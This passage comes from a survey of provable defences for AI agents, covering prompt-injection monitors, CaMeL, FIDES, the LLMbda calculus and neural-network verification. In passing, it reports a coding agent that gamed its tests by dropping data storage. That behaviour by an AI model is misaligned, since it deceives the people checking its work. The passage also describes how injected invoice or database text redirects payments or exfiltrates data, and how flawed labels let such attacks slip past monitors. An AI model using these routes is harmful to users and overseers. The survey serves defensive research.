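The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent and shuts the agent out if the score falls too low. The score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refused or anomalous call. Since the sample banking rules require a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, one refused call stops payments for a while. An attacker who cannot steal money might still be able to interrupt legitimate payments.

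Suresh and Gao call the guarantee deterministic because the system is designed to let a call reach a tool only if it satisfies the rules. The evidence that the code follows this design is 593 tests, not a machine-checked proof, so the guarantee is not certified in the sense used here.

They tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with 949 prompt injection cases, and on InjecAgent, which has 1,054.

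| Test set and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completion of tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The same rules let some of GPT-4o's harmful calls through, so the monitor alone does not explain the zeros. Some of the successful attacks only aimed to make the model write certain text, which a monitor of tool calls does not check. In the others, the attacker chose an argument that the rules did not protect, or supplied it through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The monitor applied its rules correctly in these cases, but the rules were incomplete.

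### Constrained decoding

Software can also restrict what a model writes, before the model makes any tool call. A language model produces text one fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and ordinary code picks one. In constrained decoding, that code first sets the probability to zero for any fragment that would make it impossible to complete the text in the required format.

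Suppose a payment request must contain a payee from an approved list and an amount of at most four digits. At every step, the text so far is the beginning of some valid request. This invariant holds whatever probabilities the model assigns. If generation ends only when the request is complete, the result always has the right form. A length limit can break this guarantee by cutting the text off before the request is complete.

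The guarantee covers the form of the output but not its correctness. The assistant can still choose the wrong supplier from the list or the wrong four-digit amount. A strict format can also hide a problem. If the only valid answers are "genuine" and "suspect", the model must give one of them even when the invoice is illegible.

### The falling cost of proof

Few projects could spare the 25 person-years it took to design, write and verify seL4. In 2026, AI systems began to do most of the proof writing, and the most striking early results were in mathematics. Anthropic reported that dozens of agents running Claude had written the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that a mathematician held a five-year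 grant for the same task.

The company Axiom Math then took on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious discrepancies that the team had to resolve.

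People can trust such a proof without reading 43 million lines, because a small program at the centre of Lean checks every step. The AI system that wrote the proof does not have to be trusted. Similarly, the payment monitor is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects proposals from an untrusted model. People still have to check that the theorem is the right one. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, and a program confirmed that Claude's statement of it matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

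In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned these tests into specifications, proved that the programs do not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

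The proofs replaced estimates from sampled inputs with certificates for every input in a stated set. They are still very long, at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, but people no longer have to write them. Proving that a library never crashes is also a modest result, since the library may still return wrong answers.

In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved more demanding properties of the library that encrypts messages for Signal, for example that stealing today's keys does not expose yesterday's messages. Their agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the library's unmodified machine code. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, more than twice the length of seL4's verified code, and Lean cannot check those lines against the real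 world.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They write for a company that sells verification, but the Signal figures support their claim. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) gives an anecdote about how a missing requirement can spoil a result. A coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and it passed every test. A proof against a specification that left out storage would also have succeeded.

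### Harmful actions within the permitted range

Making proofs easier to produce does not prevent harmful actions that the rules allow. Suppose a fraudster sends a forged invoice for €9,900 and the assistant treats it as genuine. Because s is zero, the monitor approves the payment. The invariant still holds, but the company has lost €9,900. The fraudster can try again the next day, and the theorem guarantees only that the losses will not exceed €3.65 million a year.

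The owner can narrow the range of payments allowed by setting a lower limit, listing approved payees or requiring a person to confirm large payments. Each restriction also delays or blocks some legitimate payments, and none prevents every bad one. With a list of payees, for example, the assistant can still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. In one of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, a simpler monitor that limited only the number and lifetime of calls allowed eight calls before reaching its limit.

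Agenra's trials exposed a similar gap. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had made under attack, the original rules allowed five calls that sent Alice public text from the wrong source. Those calls followed the rules on recipient, confidentiality level and number of sends. The researchers closed the gap with a rule about the text's source, which a payment counter does not record.

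## Proofs about what untrusted text can influence

The rule that closed the gap in Agenra's trials concerned where a text came from. The owner of the payments assistant wants the same kind of rule, one requiring that the text of an invoice never determine who receives the money.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay supplier B's latest invoice. Let t stand for the trusted inputs, which are the user's request and the company's list of supplier accounts, and let u stand for the text of the invoice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the definition compares probabilities. The invoice does not interfere with the payee if

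Pr(payee = a | t, u) = Pr(payee = a | t, u′)

for every account a, all trusted inputs t and any two invoice texts u and u′. This is noninterference applied to the payee field. The amount may still depend on the invoice, as it has to.

The equation rules out some tasks. If the user says "pay whoever sent the latest invoice", the payee has to depend on u. An assistant with this guarantee must refuse the task or make an exception, so the requirement itself makes the assistant somewhat less useful, however well engineers implement it.

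### Labels

A monitor observes only one run, so it has to enforce a stricter rule, here one about where data comes from. This method, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. Every piece of data carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a value computed from several inputs is labelled U if any of them is. Secrecy labels work similarly. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them.

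The proof of noninterference uses the invariant that if two runs have the same trusted inputs and random choices but different invoices, every value labelled T is the same in both. This is true at the start, and it stays true because a step produces a T value only from other T values. So if the monitor refuses any payment whose payee is labelled U, the two runs cannot pay different accounts.

This argument assumes that both runs take the same steps. Suppose the program pays supplier C if the invoice mentions a discount, and supplier B otherwise. Both account numbers come from the trusted list, but the invoice's text determines which one is paid. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore tracks both where a value's characters came from and what led the agent to choose that value. A sound system has to add a condition's label to everything that depends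 on the condition.

Labelling is harder with language models because a model computes its output from its whole context, whereas in an ordinary program one can see which inputs a result uses. Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to trace labels through the model's computation, so they give the output the most restrictive label of anything in the context. Once the assistant has read one invoice, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, and the monitor must refuse all its payments.

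### CaMeL

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so that the agent follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

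Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this flaw with CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For supplier B's invoice, CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, look up B's account and pay.
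2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records that the amount came from the invoice and the account number from the supplier list.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy. The owner might accept an amount from an invoice but require a payee from a trusted source. If the account number came from the invoice, the interpreter would block the payment or ask the user.

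The first two steps ensure that an invoice cannot add a new action to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee is weaker than noninterference, because untrusted text can still select among branches that the plan already contains. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case. When a user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Text in the file could then determine which branch ran, and an attack succeeded with the policy checks switched off.

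The policies stop such attacks but also block a lot of legitimate work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% for AgentDojo tasks completed by CaMeL. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, it completed 67% of them with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 38% with either model. With only 16 tasks, these results are uncertain by 20 points or more in each direction.

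They also paired each task with nine attacks. Five attacks succeeded in the 622 completed runs without policies, and none succeeded in the 588 completed runs with them. The difference is small because the attacks in about two-thirds of the pairs required an action that the plan for the user's task would never include, so they would fail regardless of the policies.

The defences differ more clearly on newer attacks. On cases generated for *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that relies on a language model, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. An owner who only needs a low failure rate may prefer the filter, though its 7.5% is an estimate for those attacks only.

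CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as its user's request, including a line that an attacker had planted in the database, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

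The researchers propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. They tested this design on 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test could not show any benefit for that model.

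Protecting agents this way seems to reduce their usefulness less as models improve. In a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. It shows its planning model the trusted parts of tool results and hides only the untrusted parts in variables. The model may open a variable, but its conversation then becomes untrusted and it loses access to consequential tools such as payments.

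They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

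FIDES recovers some of the task performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. There, the policy allows many actions even in an untrusted conversation, and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the agent without checks and none against any agent with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers judged that none were genuine. They had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, so the count of zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right. In a real deployment, nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

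The theorem behind FIDES establishes explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the data an attacker can see afterwards is the same whatever the secrets were. It does not cover what the attacker learns from the choice of actions. For example, if the assistant emails a supplier only when the company's balance exceeds €50,000, the email reveals that the balance is above that figure, even if it doesn't mention the balance. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after a tool call that might read a secret. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

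FIDES also allows deliberate exceptions. The quarantined model can answer a question about untrusted text with yes or no, and a policy may allow actions based on that answer because it carries only one bit. The answer can still determine whether a supplier gets paid, although it is too short to contain a new account number. The evaluation did not use this feature.

Completion rates may make such systems look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that without such a system, a cautious owner would have a person approve every consequential action. The paper counts those approvals on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. An ordinary agent needed about 48 across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Without approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24% of the tasks, FIDES 50%, and a version whose planner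 knew the policies 59%.

That version can prompt the user to endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted. A user who wants the agent to carry out ten items from an emailed list can then approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, the endorsement also covers any line an attacker has added to the email. The evaluation assumed that users would notice and stop attacks, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

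### The LLMbda calculus

A guarantee from labels depends on the interpreter getting every label right. Garby and colleagues found several errors in CaMeL's. In some cases, inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value trusted. Another error involves branches that the program does not take. They illustrate it with a secret bank balance, but it affects trust labels too. Consider this program, in which both account numbers come from the trusted list:

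- Set *flag* to true and *payee* to supplier C.
- If the invoice contains the word "urgent", set *flag* to false.
- If *flag* is true, set *payee* to supplier B.
- Pay *payee*.

If the invoice is urgent, *flag* becomes false and untrusted. The program skips the third line, so *payee* remains supplier C and keeps its trusted label. If the invoice is not urgent, the program pays supplier B, which is also labeled trusted. The invoice has determined the payee, yet a policy that requires a trusted payee would allow both payments.

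CaMeL can also leak information through its retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. The loop retries programs that fail, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. Because the loop does not track labels, repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, in three ways:

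- A program can hold a conversation with a language model, make a temporary copy of it, or clear it.
- It can run the model's reply as code.
- Every value has a label, as does the conversation, and a program can test labels before it acts.

When the program runs a reply as code, the code inherits the label of the conversation that produced the reply. If an attacker's text has reached that conversation, everything the code computes is untrusted. The interpreter also stops the run if an untrusted condition would lead to a change in a trusted conversation.

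The main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. Take two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each trusted outcome, such as the payee, in the two cases. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that some ω exists with

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome, and total probability of ω ≤ 1.

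If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The payee then has the same probabilities whatever the invoice contains, which is noninterference as defined earlier. A run that a policy blocks counts as unfinished, so an invoice can prevent a payment but cannot redirect one. The invoice's influence is also limited by how often runs fail to finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one invoice and 4% with another, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences over all outcomes) is at most 3%.

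The proof constructs ω from a second, imaginary interpreter. As soon as a computation becomes untrusted, this interpreter skips it and uses an empty value instead. Since the interpreter never uses untrusted data, it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter, so it gives every trusted outcome at least as much probability.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean and wrote the interpreter in Lean too. A further theorem shows that the interpreter produces outcomes with exactly the probabilities that the main theorem describes. The guarantee makes no assumption about the model's good behaviour, but it does depend on the following:

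- The model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution, given the conversation so far.
- Developers label every data source correctly and place checks on every sensitive tool.
- Tools and data sources behave like functions inside the program. The theorem does not yet model free interaction with outside services.
- Lean's compiler and the code that contacts the model over the network work correctly.

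The theorem also compares only the results of runs, not how long they take. Tallam and Miller note that running time can reveal a secret, as can the number of times a program repeats a harmless request.

### Deliberate exceptions

The LLMbda calculus has a command, *endorse*, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that untrusted data cannot cause secrets to leak, however a program uses this command. But the guarantee about the payee does not cover data the program has endorsed.

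Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on the same banking tasks as CaMeL. Randori first runs its program on artificial data, so that it can correct mistakes without learning anything from real untrusted text. It must also choose its endorsements at this stage. With its checks on, it completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5, about the same as CaMeL without policies, given the uncertainty.

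In 1,296 runs across three models, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsements, the agent blocks this attack but also cannot do the task when the file is genuine. When the researchers removed the endorsement command, task completion with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%. The CaMeL paper had already described the same attack and excluded it from the threats its system covers.

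Santos-Grueiro makes exceptions narrower. In his system, Context-to-Execution Integrity, trusted code can check a value from untrusted text and release it into one specific field. For example, a file path from an error log may fill a command's path field but may not choose the command. In 400 coding trials, the system completed 231 tasks safely, and he observed no unauthorised action. That result is evidence from a sample, and the design also relies on correct policies and on the code that checks released values.

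### Wrong policies and false content

Owners have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that most users can do this well. Suppose the owner of the payments assistant protects the payee field but forgets a tool that edits the supplier list. An invoice could then change supplier B's account number, and the next payment would go to the new account, which would be labeled trusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a requirement on a whole run, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".

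Attackers can also supply false information without giving any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied untrusted text that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. Against several leading defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Separating instructions from data is not enough if the model still reads trusted and untrusted data mixed together.

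Even perfect separation cannot protect a field that the policy allows untrusted text to fill. The payment amount has to come from supplier B's invoice, so a fraudster who changes it from €990 to €9,900 violates no rule about the payee. The owner could require the amount to match a purchase order, which would give the monitor a trusted figure to compare it with. For an invoice without a purchase order, the only automatic protection is the daily limit.

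## Proofs about a network's weights

A forged invoice for €9,900 breaks none of the payment monitor's rules, so the owner relies on the fraud classifier to catch it. The classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, which the proofs about the surrounding software do not cover. The owner wants the classifier to give the same answer when dust or a fraudster slightly changes the image. Certifying this requires a verifier, a program that analyses the weights.

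The owner must first choose a perturbation set, the exact set of changed inputs that the certificate will cover. A common choice lets every pixel value change by at most ε. If the classifier labels the scanned image x₀ as suspect, the property to prove is

suspect(x) > genuine(x) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i,

where suspect(x) and genuine(x) are the classifier's scores for the two labels. As with a language model's possible outputs, there are far too many such images to test one by one.

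### Bounds and cases

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often relu(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation computes limits on the possible values at each step of the network. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because y is the absolute value of x. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it treats the two units as independent, although they can never both output 1.

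Better forms of bound propagation keep track of how each unit depends on the input. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line through the function's two endpoints. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels and the bound is exact. In larger networks the bound is rarely exact, because the line lies above the function everywhere between the endpoints, by as much as 0.5 at z = 0, and this gap accumulates from layer to layer.

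Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is a linear function with a maximum of 1, so even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer. Branch and bound repeats this splitting. It bounds the output over the whole perturbation set, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the set in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts that its bound proves satisfy the property and keeps splitting the others until none remain or it finds a counterexample. For networks of ReLU units, this always gives an answer eventually.

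However, it may take a very long time. A unit is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the perturbation set. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n of them can have up to 2^n combinations. The example has two undecided units and therefore four combinations, though one split settles both. With 300 undecided units, there can be up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

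Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be hard. A set of test networks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why. Each network encodes a logical formula whose variables are true or false. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half rejects any input other than 0 or 1. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

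### The collision-avoidance networks

The first serious application of network verification was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

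Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. The specialised verifiers of the time could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, which extends the standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. As it searches for a counterexample, it lets some units temporarily violate relu(z) = max(0, z), then repairs them. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to decide all the others.

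Reluplex checked ten properties, four on many networks and six on one network each. For example, it proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, and that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proofs were slow. One property took about 110 hours across 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

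Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Reluplex settled. This property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. Such mistakes are easier to find in ACAS Xu than in most networks, because its inputs are physical quantities and engineers can state what the advice should be across a region of inputs.

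Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In a 2026 competition with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including every case that Reluplex had failed to finish.

### The 2026 verification competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers scale the scores so that every set of problems counts equally.

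The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first, solving 94% of them. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also came first that year. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%.

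SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and applies bound propagation but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

The overall percentages hide large differences between sets, and almost a third of the problems came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
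|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

These shares are not success rates for randomly chosen images, because the designers of several sets had removed the easiest problems.

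The largest network in the table, VGG-16, was not the hardest to verify. It is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its set has only 18 problems, each about a single image, and some allow just one pixel to change. When fewer pixels can change, fewer units are likely to be undecided, so there may be only a few cases to check even in a huge network.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers. They use attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. The problems allow every colour value to change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and too small for a person to notice. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies exponentials. Unlike a ReLU unit, this calculation does not become linear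 when split into two cases, so the bounds stay loose for longer.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This result warrants caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets. The designers of the vision transformer set had also removed most problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. A program that always answered "proved" could have matched ACT's score unless a competitor found a counterexample.

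Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. Relying on a certificate therefore means trusting the verifier that issued it. The organisers want tools to eventually output a proof of every property they claim to have verified, so that a small independent program could check the proof, as Lean does for mathematical proofs.

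### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers. But a computer rounds after each operation, so its answer can depend on the order of the calculation. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If the scores for "suspect" and "genuine" are almost equal, a difference this small can change the label, even when a correct proof rules out such a change for the real-number function.

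Verifiers also use rounded arithmetic. Reluplex did so for speed and periodically corrected the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so the judges might have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample just outside the permitted set. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

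This makes the judging consistent, but the gap remains because the reference software also rounds, and other software or hardware may round differently. The owner of the fraud classifier could demand a proof that the "suspect" score is the highest by some margin. That would help if the margin exceeded the largest possible rounding error, but someone would also have to bound that error.

### Training networks to be verifiable

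Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's output over a perturbation set around each example and penalises weights for which those bounds allow a wrong answer. This discourages arrangements such as relu(x) + relu(−x), where interval arithmetic gives a loose bound.

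The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for image classifiers trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the label.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
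| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Protecting against larger changes lowers accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images by 26 points when the permitted change rises from 2/255 to 8/255. The wider network's certified accuracy is 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, because the verifier could not settle 14.3% of the images within 1,000 seconds each.

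In principle, a network can become verifiable without losing accuracy. According to the 2021 textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, theorems show that interval arithmetic can verify a suitable approximation of a given network, but building the approximation is likely to take exponentially many units.

A certified accuracy of 66% is measured on a sample of test images, so it is only an estimate for new images. To check a particular invoice, the owner can run the verifier on its scan. If a fraudster changed the image by no more than ε, the perturbation set around the scan also contains the original, so a certificate shows that both get the same label. The certificate does not show that the label is correct, so a good forgery labeled "genuine" may also get one.

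### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Branch and bound does not use insight into how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained networks' internal computations, could provide that insight and shorten the proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

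Suppose K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers. Testing every input would take about 16.8 million runs. If the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof could instead compare the attention the network gives to each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and check that it copies each number correctly. The proof must also show that everything else in the network has too little effect to change the answer.

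Gross and colleagues used explanations of how a network works, at varying levels of detail, to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They found preliminary evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs. The bounds can also be used to test an explanation, because a loose bound suggests that the explanation misses part of what the network does. The main obstacle was the effects left unexplained, which had no apparent structure. Anyone writing a proof has to assume that all of these effects act in the worst direction, and these worst cases compound.

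Later work has moved to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in the model with a short symbolic program and adjusts the rest so that nothing bypasses it. The resulting circuit has three connections, and the paper verifies several of its properties over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the modified model, not to GPT-2 as released.

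In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, in an unmodified GPT-2. Previous research had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the numbers that represent the words in 60 sentences. They proved that one head kept its main focus in every sentence, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

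Zhang and colleagues also reported that the model's first choice for the next fragment of text stayed ahead of its 19 closest rivals for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of every other fragment in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for 20 of 50. The changes were far smaller than the difference between one word and another. The results also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. They call the results sound, but such an estimate cannot support a certificate in the sense used here.

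Explanations can also be fragile. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines simplified stand-ins that researchers use to label a model's internal features. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that subject. After a small change in wording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Ladner and Althoff bounded the difference between the stand-ins and GPT-2 one layer at a time, and the match was worse in later layers. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify cut its bound by about 90%.

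### The distance to current language models

The version of GPT-2 that these researchers studied has 124 million parameters. Some current open-weight language models have a trillion or more, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. A language model also needs 1,000 passes through its network to produce an answer of 1,000 fragments, and each pass depends on the results of the earlier ones.

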